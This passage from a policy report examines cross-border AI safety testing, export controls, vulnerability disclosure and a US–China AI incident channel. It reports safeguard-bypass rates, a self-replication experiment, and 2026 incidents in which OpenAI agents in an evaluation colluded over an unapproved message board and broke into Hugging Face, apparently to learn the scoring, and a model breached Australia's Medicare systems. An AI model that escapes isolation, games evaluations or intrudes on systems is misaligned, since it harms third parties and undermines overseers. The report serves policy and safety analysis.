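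Anthropic's researchers followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic had reasons to stress this result, since it competes with Z.ai and has long argued for caution about powerful models, but anyone with enough chips can repeat the test.

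In October the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage simulated cyberattacks. The model completed three at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an openly available model. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October, rating the model's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

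All of these results came out after the weights were public. CAISI published its results about three weeks after the release, when Z.ai could no longer recall the model. Open weights allow thorough testing, but the testing usually happens too late to affect the release.

### Kimi K3, tested before the weights were out

The joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had the opposite strengths. AISI and CAISI published it on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model as a hosted service and four days before it released the weights.

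*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against an average of 76 per cent for the leading American models. The institutes did not name the American models, as Shen (2026) points out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average. The institutes also used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models 28.5. K3 completed all the steps in one attempt out of ten, so it can attack a small, badly defended network by itself once someone has let it in.

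The institutes ran only some of their hacking tests, citing the specifics of K3's hosting set-up. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench and is less certain than their estimates for other models. AISI had said it would run its standard comparison once the weights were public. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published them under a custom licence.

The K3 test is the best available example of what American and British testers could do if Chinese companies did not release their model weights. The testers could give an early warning about the model's main abilities, but with fewer tests and wider margins of error.

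### Chinese objections

The Chinese government appears not to have published a technical reply to any of CAISI's 2026 assessments. Chinese commentary disputes the American findings in more general terms. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap between the two countries' top models at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A gap in percentage points is hard to compare with CAISI's gap in months. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on two of CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks and level with it on the third, so a suite of easier tests could produce a gap as small as the Chinese figure.

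The purpose of such work is also disputed. In September the editors of the Chinese journal 文化纵横 introduced a translated American think-tank report on the dangers of Chinese AI, writing that talk of security threats ultimately served to lobby for suppressing China. The report recommended that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese AI release. The editors were not responding to CAISI, but CAISI is part of Commerce and would be the obvious body to write those assessments.

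This objection has some merit. CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation compared cost and market adoption as well as security, and its title included the phrase "shortcomings and risks". How many months China is behind matters more to a trade official than to someone trying to prevent an accident. The numbers may be sound, and the hijacking result for GLM-5.2 was favourable to Z.ai, but a Chinese developer that expects a test to be used as evidence for sanctions has little reason to help with it.

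### What Chinese testers have been able to do

The most capable American models are closed, so Chinese testers cannot download them. OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused service to any company more than half owned by Chinese companies, wherever it is based. These are company policies, though Anthropic's ownership test resembles the affiliates rule that BIS issued the same month.

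Some published Chinese work on American models uses open weights. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether a model acting as an agent could copy itself onto a computer and start the copy running without human help. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in half of the trials, and a Qwen model from Alibaba succeeded in 90 per cent. The model had to copy its own weights, so the researchers needed those weights on their own machines. Nobody could have run the experiment on a closed American model without the developer's cooperation.

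The rest of this testing relies on hosted access. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, published a risk analysis of leading models from several countries, including closed American ones. It assessed seven dangers, among them hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication, and set a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk in each. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking, though the analysis came nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

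Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, started a public monitoring platform in November 2025. The platform runs existing benchmarks on models from 15 developers in China, the United States and Europe, and combines a score for dangerous abilities with one for safeguards into a risk index. Readers can use the results to compare companies over time, but the tests cover each model only in the form customers use. If a closed model refuses a dangerous question, the results don't show whether it could have answered.

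No Chinese body appears to have published tests like those CAISI ran on American models with their classifiers switched off. Such tests would require an American company's agreement. Chinese institutes could study American open-weight models as closely as CAISI studied GLM-5.2, but other American models cause more concern. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes in a November report that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with the Chinese ones on price and performance. The committee regards this as a commercial weakness, but it also means that Chinese testers can fully examine only American models that are well behind the frontier.

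### How distillation disputes narrow access

Chinese access to American models is shrinking because of accusations that Chinese companies use the models' outputs to train their own, an issue unrelated to testing. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. The House committee now states that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models, and it wants to penalise illicit extraction. The American side also planned to raise the issue in the government talks.

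The size of the effect is disputed, and the hacking tests complicate the argument. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse at exploits than the leading American models. One plausible reason is that American companies block most answers about exploits, so a distiller can collect good answers on ordinary programming but few on attacks. If so, safeguards built against misuse also slow the spread of dangerous skills. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, which suggests that any such effect is temporary.

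Defences against distillation affect testers directly. Companies check who their customers are, look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. OpenAI requires organisations to verify their identity with a government document before they can use some of its models. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts and security-research programmes, which an honest academic tester would also use, because they were among the routes the fraudulent accounts had taken.

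An evaluation can look much like distillation to the provider. The joint test of K3 allowed up to 100 million tokens for each of ten attempts at the simulated network, or up to a billion tokens in one experiment. If a Shanghai laboratory sent that much traffic to an American model, in systematic batches and through an overseas intermediary, the provider would have good reason to block it.

Developers restrict access to a model's reasoning even more, because rivals can train on it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the full reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Users of the leading closed models now usually see a summary, which may omit a statement in the reasoning that the model is probably being tested.

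These company policies do not depend on export law. The best argument for Commerce's June order, however, was that distillation is a slow transfer of technology. If Commerce came to treat it that way, the policies could become legal duties, and a company would need a licence to exempt a Chinese safety institute from them.

### The network of institutes, without China

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the one standing arrangement governments have built for testing models together. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name as CAISI had done six months earlier.

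The members test models jointly to see whether institutes in different countries get the same result from the same model. In the first round, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, sticking to a given text, and languages. They found that small differences in method could noticeably change the scores. The second round, in 2025, tested the safeguards of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. A third, in July 2025, tested agents, including whether they leak sensitive information or assist in fraud.

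The models in the first two exercises all had downloadable weights, so each institute could run an identical copy without an export licence. If the members had chosen a closed American model a few months later, licence applications to send its weights to Singapore or Kenya would have faced a presumption of denial under the January 2025 rule.

Closer testing usually involves two countries at a time. American and British testers examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before its release in late 2024. They did the same with K3 in July 2026. Two months later, the US government reportedly asked American companies to make British testers wait.

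China is not a member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It attended the AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, but the ten founding members left it out when they agreed to form the network the following year. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign institutes. The association includes universities, laboratories and think tanks, and has no known power to require a company to submit a model for testing. One of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on the American Entity List since March 2025, so an American partner might need a licence to send it an unpublished testing tool.

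Export controls would not stop China from joining the kind of exercise the network already runs. The tests used public models, and members publish many of their methods. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, is inviting public comments until February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating how much AI helps people do dangerous things. The second exercise included Mandarin, and a Chinese institute could have repeated it from the published description. China's absence is a political choice by the members and by Beijing, and a joint test on an open-weight model would be one of the easiest ways to start cooperating.

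### If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights

Tighter American controls would have little effect on Chinese testers, because the companies already refuse them most of what a licence requirement could block. American allies have more to lose, as AISI discovered in June and September.

Chinese controls could affect testing much more, because nearly everything CAISI knows about Chinese models comes from weights the companies chose to publish. The October draft would let this continue by automatically licensing open releases. If officials began refusing those licences, CAISI, AISI and the Japanese institute would immediately have to rely on hosted access for every new model, though they could still study older ones.

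They would then have to rely on the developer for much of what they now check themselves. A company can change a hosted model between tests, or give a tester it recognises a more cautious version. It can also retire a model, so nobody can repeat the experiment. Sending tests to a Chinese server could also raise an American licensing question. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025, so an American security firm that sent it unpublished attack code as part of a test might be exporting technology to a listed organisation. Downloading Z.ai's weights doesn't carry that risk, because the American firm sends Z.ai nothing.

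The House committee believes that Chinese developers have started to turn wide use of their free models into revenue, which could lead some of them to keep their best models closed even if Beijing never refuses a licence. Size also limits who can test the models. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs at least 20 H200 chips just to load, so many small institutes cannot run it even with published weights.

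Fewer open releases would make some people safer, because providers can keep the safeguards on a hosted model and cut off abusers. If Fasano and colleagues are right about GLM-5.3, it should probably have stayed closed for longer. Its two-week delay would have been a good time for foreign institutes to examine the weights in confidence and tell Z.ai which safeguards failed. But under the October draft, a licence to share weights privately would probably be harder to get than a licence to publish them. Until that changes, Chinese companies will have trouble getting thorough foreign tests before release, and the testers will usually have to wait until the weights are public.

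## Reporting vulnerabilities and AI incidents across borders

A tester who finds a fault in a foreign model has to tell the developer before anyone can repair it. Security researchers have sent such reports about ordinary software for decades, and both countries have regulated them. The United States nearly required a licence for many of these reports in 2015, apparently without meaning to, and took years to write an exemption. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. The record on AI is much shorter, because the two countries only announced a channel for incident warnings in September 2026.

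### How a spyware control caught bug reports

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items and write them into their own export laws. It had 41 members in 2015, according to Steptoe's *Proposed Cybersecurity Export Rule*. China is not a member. In December 2013 the group added controls connected with "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences or hides from its monitoring tools to take data or run an outsider's commands. European companies had been selling such software to governments that used it against dissidents.

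The members controlled the systems that build and deliver intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. If they had listed it, a traveller with an infected laptop would have been exporting it. The later American version of the controls also leaves it out, as Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains.

The control on technology was the problem for researchers. To convince a company that a flaw is serious, a researcher usually explains how an attacker could get past the program's defences and run their own code, and often supplies a short working attack. Someone developing intrusion software needs the same explanation. Whether a researcher needed a licence depended on what the report contained, even if the researcher wanted to get the flaw fixed.

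The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2015) proposed the American version on 20 May 2015. According to The Government Contractor, it would have required a licence for every destination except Canada and allowed almost no exemptions. Steptoe warned that the burden on companies could be prohibitive. Google told BIS that it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, because its engineers in different countries use emails, bug trackers and meetings to discuss flaws. Under the deemed-export rule, a conversation with a foreign colleague in California could have counted as an export.

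BIS never put that draft into force. But other members had already adopted the 2013 controls, and in 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because it found the Japanese version too hard to comply with. At such contests, researchers demonstrate new flaws and the sponsor passes them on to the manufacturers. One contest is a small loss, but it is a documented case in which an export control aimed at spyware stopped people from reporting flaws.

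### The exemption for disclosure and incident response

BIS took the complaints back to the other Wassenaar members, and in December 2017 they agreed to narrow the controls, according to DLA Piper's *BIS interim final rule* (2021). The main change for researchers was a note on the technology entry that excludes anything exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

According to DLA Piper, the US defines vulnerability disclosure as reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating a fix, "for the purpose of resolving the vulnerability". It defines incident response as exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. A researcher who tells Microsoft about a flaw in Windows is disclosing a vulnerability under the first definition, but one who sells the flaw to a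 broker is not, because the broker will not fix it.

The exemption depends on the recipient and the purpose, and nobody has to apply for it. It also covers confidential reports, which the exclusion for published information does not. These features make it the best existing model for a safety exemption in AI.

The United States did not adopt the exemption until a rule that took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after Wassenaar introduced the original controls. The delay did little harm to American researchers because the same rule adopted the controls, which had not applied to them before. In the European Union, the original controls applied for several years without the exemption.

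The same American rule created License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), which lets people send the controlled tools themselves to most destinations without a licence. However, ACE excludes government users in countries that raise national-security concerns, as HSToday notes, and China is one of them. Private recipients in China also face restrictions, but these do not apply to vulnerability disclosure, incident response or deemed exports, according to the text in PocketLaw's *Section 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*.

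Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept's New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) describes an allowance for national computer emergency teams. The allowance covers only a few friendly places on the list of concern, such as Israel and Taiwan, so the Chinese team does not benefit. Microsoft objected that the limits also cover people acting on a government's behalf, whom a company cannot always identify. BIS kept the limits in the final rule it issued on 26 May 2022, which Baker McKenzie's *BIS Updates License Exceptions Related to Cybersecurity Items* summarises.

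| Recipient in China | Explanation of a flaw, sent to get it fixed | Tool that delivers an attack, sent for the same reason |
|---|---|---|
| Private company not on the Entity List | no licence | no licence, under ACE |
| Government agency or national emergency team | probably no licence | licence |
| Company on the Entity List | licence may be needed | licence |

The last row shows a gap in the 2017 exemption, which removes information from one entry on the control list but leaves it subject to the EAR. Sharing that information with a company on the Entity List can therefore still require a licence. An American researcher who found a dangerous fault in a model from Z.ai, a listed company, could publish the finding without permission, but might need a licence to tell Z.ai privately so that it could repair the fault first.

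BIS has closed this gap once, with a safety exemption for Huawei, a Chinese company that the United States regards as a threat. When BIS listed Huawei in 2019, it temporarily allowed companies to keep telling Huawei about security flaws in Huawei's equipment, and in August 2020 it made a version of that permission permanent. It did so because networks outside China depended on that equipment. The same reasoning could apply to Chinese open-weight models, which a great many companies outside China depended on by late 2026.

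### China's two-day rule

China's rule sends the same kind of report to the state. Three agencies issued it on 12 July 2021, and it took effect on 1 September, according to Mok's *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021). Makers of network products, which include most software and connected devices, must patch flaws promptly and help users protect themselves. They must also report every flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still lists the two-day deadline.

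The Chinese text requires a product's maker to report a vulnerability to the government within two days, but only encourages independent researchers to report what they find. It also forbids illegally collecting, selling or publishing information about vulnerabilities. Some foreign coverage made the rule sound broader. ITPro's *China tightens the reins on cyber security* said that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government, and that no one may collect, sell or publish information about one.

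Under Article 9, a researcher who wants to publish a flaw before the maker has a patch must first assess with the maker whether early publication is necessary, and report to the authorities. The article also bars anyone from sharing information about an undisclosed flaw with a foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai may therefore tell Microsoft about an undisclosed flaw in Windows, but may not warn a German hospital that uses Windows or the American government's cybersecurity agency.

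Foreign observers worry most about how the ministry uses the reports. B2B Cyber Security's *China*, a German account of a report by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the council's experts suspect that the ministry's database supplies state hackers with unpatched flaws. In 2022, Microsoft similarly attributed Chinese state hackers' growing use of unknown flaws partly to the rule's first year. The link is plausible but hard to prove, because those hackers also find flaws themselves and get them from other sources.

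Like China, the United States has kept software flaws for its own use. The US National Security Agency kept a Windows flaw secret for years and told Microsoft only after losing control of its tool for exploiting it. Criminals and other states then used the tool, and in 2017 it helped spread the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. American officials decide case by case whether to disclose flaws the government finds. The Chinese rule goes further because it requires companies to report the flaws they find to the government.

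### The penalty on Alibaba Cloud

The best-known test of the rule came within three months. On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun, a security researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, reported a flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains it. Log4j is a free component that a great many programs use to record events. The flaw let an attacker take over a computer by getting it to record a single line of text. Soon called Log4Shell, it became public on 9 December and was one of the most serious flaws in years.

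The ministry said it first heard of the flaw that day, from another organisation. Later in December it suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing security information, because the company had not reported the flaw promptly. It did not announce a fine.

Alibaba Cloud may not have broken the rule, since the duty to report within two days falls on a product's maker and Apache maintains Log4j. Alibaba Cloud may have counted as a maker because its own products used the component. The ministry did not object to the company reporting the vulnerability to Apache, which Article 9 allows. The lesson for Chinese companies was to tell the state quickly as well.

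There seems to be no clear measure of whether Chinese researchers now report fewer flaws to foreign companies. Chen's report went to an American organisation 12 weeks after the rule took effect, so such reports did not stop entirely. Vendors credit people who report flaws, so someone could count the Chinese names, but researchers can ask to stay anonymous, and the rule gives them a reason to. Any decline might also have begun before the rule. In 2018 Beijing stopped Chinese teams from entering foreign hacking contests, and in 2020 the United States put Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company whose staff had reported many flaws, on the Entity List.

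The rule's drafters had ordinary software in mind, but it could also matter for AI. Whether a language model counts as a network product is unsettled. If it does, a foreign tester who reported a fault in Kimi K3 to Moonshot would have to assume that the Chinese government would have the details within two days, and a Chinese researcher who broke through Claude's safeguards could tell Anthropic but not AISI.

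Early disclosure to a government is also riskier for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the fault remains in every downloaded copy. A developer can repair a hosted model for all users at once, which may leave little time to exploit the fault.

### The channel for AI incidents

Neither precedent gives governments a way to warn each other directly about AI. American officials proposed one in New York on 20 September 2026. The proposal covered AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

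Both governments announced the channel at the end of that week's summit. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers it in one sentence, which says the two countries agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The ministry mentions a planned memorandum on military crisis communication separately, so the AI channel does not seem to be part of it.

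The announcement was closer to a plan than to a working service. A week later, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something Washington would propose. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel so that either could promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models", in the words of Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He gave no start date and did not explain how either side would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

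A week after the speech, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what the recipient should do next. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was open or had been used.

Bessent's wording leaves some likely cases unclear. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital during a test, the United States would be expected to warn China. But if a criminal in Texas used a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 to attack an American bank, the model would be Chinese and Beijing would probably know nothing about the attack. The wording also relies on each government hearing about its own companies' failures. Anthropic's June promise to report bypasses and misuse to American officials was voluntary and applied to only one company.

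Who staffs the official channel also affects how export rules apply. Diplomats could pass on a warning without trouble. But if Chinese military intelligence received the messages, an American company contributing technical details would be subject to the rule on military-intelligence users that Lutnick cited in June. The US government could license its own message, so export law is a smaller obstacle to the official channel than to direct contact between companies.

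Several analysts have looked for lessons in older hotlines. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, points to the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow. He argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when an incident should be reported, and that one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. An incident in February 2023 supports their argument. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the defence ministers.

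### Two incidents in 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's models show what such a channel might have to carry. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated. Its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored.

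Hugging Face and other developers needed different parts of METR's findings. Hugging Face needed to know the scale of the attack and which of its systems the agents had reached. Other developers needed to know about the message board, because agents in their own tests might find a similar way to communicate. They also needed to know the agents' motive, which suggests that a test can lead agents to break out even if they are not trying to steal the answers. A notice saying only that OpenAI agents had entered Hugging Face's systems would have helped Hugging Face, but other developers would have learned very little from it.

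The second incident became public later, although it happened first. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

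Export controls are very unlikely to explain that delay. Australia is a close American ally, and OpenAI would not have needed a licence to tell Canberra that a model had entered a government website. The exemption for incident response would have covered technical details about the attack. Some of the three months may have passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach, but the Australians could not check their own systems for the intrusion until they heard about it.

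### What goes into an incident report

The parts of a full report differ in who needs them and in how close they come to controlled technology. The table lists them, starting with the part least likely to need a licence.

| Part | Example | Who needs it most | Likely to count as controlled technology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | a model entered a Medicare portal in June | the victim | very unlikely |
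| Indicators | accounts, network addresses and times that reveal the intrusion | the victim | unlikely |
| Model behaviour | agents used a message board to find out how a test was scored | other developers | unlikely for a summary, possible for full reasoning |
| Logs | the commands the agents ran and the messages they sent | investigators | possible, especially if they contain working attacks |
| Cause | the fault in training or in the test's design, and its repair | other developers | most likely |

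Indicators are fairly safe to share because they show where an intruder has been. A network address, for example, can help a defender find an attack but does not reveal how to build one.

Logs are harder to classify because a single log from an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in might contain thousands of failed commands and one that worked, which could be a new attack on widely used software. The exemption for incident response would cover sending an explanation of the attack to Hugging Face. It would be much less likely to cover sending the log to a laboratory in Beijing that only wanted to learn from it, since that laboratory would not be responsible for handling the incident. The sender could remove the working attack, but someone would first have to find it in the log.

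The cause of a fault comes closest to the legal definition of technology, because an explanation of how a company trained a model, and how it changed the training to fix the fault, is information for developing models. But the control list had no entry for frontier models at the end of 2026, so an American company could probably send this explanation to an unlisted Chinese company unless the sender knew of a forbidden use or had received a BIS letter. A new entry on training methods could change this immediately.

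Chinese companies would have more to check. The October draft could cover both a description of how a restricted model was trained and the attack methods found in logs. The 2021 rule could also bar Chinese companies from sending details of an undisclosed software flaw to a foreign laboratory that did not make the software.

The existing exemptions also fit the 2026 incidents unusually well because both were break-ins. A report that a model had given a user real help with a biological weapon would not concern a cybersecurity incident, and its details would be much more sensitive. An AI exemption copied word for word from the 2017 text would not cover such a report.

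Export law should rarely delay a useful first report from the victim, because the warning and the indicators can go out within hours and the logs and the cause can follow after a review. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, similarly suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could slow even those.

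### Other reasons to keep quiet

The fear of a licence requirement was real in 2015, and it still is for anyone who wants to send an attack tool to a Chinese agency or a private warning to a listed company. China's 2021 rule limits sharing flaws abroad, which has much the same effect on the people it covers as an export control, though it is not one. Changing the law would remove these obstacles.

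Even with an exemption, an American company may still worry that the Chinese state would exploit a flaw before anyone fixed it, and a Chinese company has the same reason to distrust American agencies. The 2017 exemption makes a report lawful but does not restrict what the recipient does with it. Developers would also be unlikely to send a foreign competitor full logs, including the reasoning they already hide from customers, just because an exemption allowed it.

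Liability gives companies another reason to wait. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A detailed report on the cause would be useful evidence in such a case, so company lawyers have good reason to approve a short notice and hold back the explanation, even though other developers could learn most from it.

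Embarrassment is harder to document as a cause of delay because companies do not cite it. The Medicare breach seems to have done little direct harm, yet it became a matter for the prime minister. A company that expects this reaction may be tempted to finish its own investigation before telling a foreign government. China's two-day deadline is meant to prevent such delays, but it applies only to reports made to Beijing.

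Warning a rival government can also reveal secrets. Suppose an American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's computers during a test. To report this, the American government would have to admit that the model was capable of the break-in, and the logs might contain Chinese documents that American intelligence agencies would like to keep. Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe that the break-in was an accident.

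## Research exchange between rivals

An American researcher who wants Chinese laboratories to use a new safety method can avoid most export-control problems by publishing it, because both countries exempt published work. But producing a paper involves reviews, committee meetings and visits that are not public. When the United States put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, scientific societies had to work out which of these activities Huawei's engineers could still join.

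### Huawei and peer review

The listing of Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates took effect on 16 May 2019. Huawei staff reviewed papers for the journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society in New York. IEEE soon told its editors to stop using Huawei staff as reviewers. Its statement of 29 May, quoted in Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts*, barred Huawei employees from "certain activities that are not generally open to the public", including parts of peer review.

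The exclusion for published work already covers manuscripts that an author sends to reviewers, but IEEE apparently did not want to rely on it without asking the government. On 2 June, after a backlash from Chinese scientists, IEEE let Huawei staff review and edit again. In *A message from the IEEE President*, Moura (2019) explained that IEEE had acted quickly to protect its volunteers from possible penalties and had then asked the government what the controls covered. According to SCMP's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees*, the government replied that the controls did not apply to IEEE's publishing.

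The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) recounts that in 2004 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. The reversal let IEEE journals go on reviewing and editing work from Iran, Cuba and three other countries. IEEE therefore had good reason to expect a favourable answer in 2019, but it still barred the reviewers before asking. Barring them unnecessarily would do IEEE less harm than the large fines it risked by letting them continue.

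### Five years of standards rules

Standards meetings took much longer to sort out. Engineers from competing companies bring unpublished designs to these meetings and argue over which one everybody should use. If a Huawei engineer was in the room, an American company could be releasing technology to a listed organisation just by explaining its proposal.

| Date | What BIS did |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2019 | allowed work with Huawei on 5G standards under a temporary licence |
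| 21 August 2019 | dropped the 5G clause, on the ground that existing rules were enough |
| 18 June 2020 | let companies release low-level technology to Huawei for writing or revising a standard |
| 9 September 2022 | extended this to everyone on the Entity List, and added software and encryption |
| 18 July 2024 | took certain releases for published standards out of the EAR entirely |

The June 2020 rule covered technology that would not have needed a licence before the listing. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Clears Way for U.S. Companies to More Fully Engage* describes it as a return to the earlier position, for standards work only and "not for commercial purposes". But the rule named only Huawei. Most of the 22 comments BIS received were complaints that companies still did not know what to do about other listed organisations.

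The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 rule, *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List*, set three conditions for release without a licence. First, the technology or software had to be in the residual class EAR99, controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or specifically for encryption. Second, the release had to be part of a "standards-related activity", meaning the development, adoption or application of a voluntary standard. Third, the resulting standard had to be intended for publication. Any other release still needed a licence, even in a private conversation between two engineers.

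In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) went further by removing certain technology and software from the scope of the regulations when someone releases it for a standard that is published or intended for publication, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department, BIS Issues New Rule To Help Safeguard U.S. Role* (2024).

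It is unclear how much standards work American companies skipped in those years. CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities* describes firms that held back because they feared breaking the rules by accident. BIS, which wrote the rules, acknowledged in 2022 that uncertainty had led companies to limit their participation, but it gave no count of meetings or proposals. It eased the rules to protect national advantage, reasoning that other countries would write the standards if Americans stayed away.

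The exemption could already be useful for AI safety. An American developer that would need a licence to email an unpublished testing tool to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence could probably present the same tool without one to a standards committee that includes the academy, provided the members meant to publish the result. China's October draft offers automatic licences for standards work, so both governments have made some allowance for sharing unpublished technical material in this setting. Standards committees are slow, though, and better suited to agreeing on how to test models than to discussing a fault in a particular model.

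### The NeurIPS dispute

An episode much like the IEEE one occurred in 2026 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference run by a foundation in San Diego. The 2025 conference received 21,575 papers and accepted 5,290 (NeurIPS, 2025), and by one count China contributed more of them than the United States.

On 23 March 2026 the organisers published a handbook for authors that barred submissions from institutions under US sanctions and linked to OFAC's search tool. The tool covers several lists, including one of "Specially Designated Nationals" (SDNs), people and organisations with whom Americans may hardly deal at all. Another lists Chinese companies whose securities Americans may not buy, including Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and the facial-recognition company Megvii. Read literally, the handbook barred papers from these companies too, although the second list restricts only investment.

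The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March by calling on Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. It also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues. Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (translated in Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). CAST stopped taking applications for grants to attend the conference. It also said it would not recognise NeurIPS 2026 papers in applications to its programmes (Huanqiu, 2026, *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明*), but it let Chinese scholarly societies assess the papers themselves and promised to accept their judgment.

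The protest extended beyond China. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, also refused to review.

The organisers apologised on 27 March. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never meant to go beyond what the law required. The corrected policy, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only SDNs and people affiliated with them, on the grounds that peer review, editing and publishing are services that Americans may not provide to them. The policy wrongly places OFAC in the State Department.

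These were sanctions lists rather than export controls, and BIS did not run them, so an exemption in the export rules would not have helped. But much like IEEE in 2019, the organisers faced several overlapping American lists and heavy penalties, and their lawyers did not regularly work on conferences.

### Did Chinese researchers stay away?

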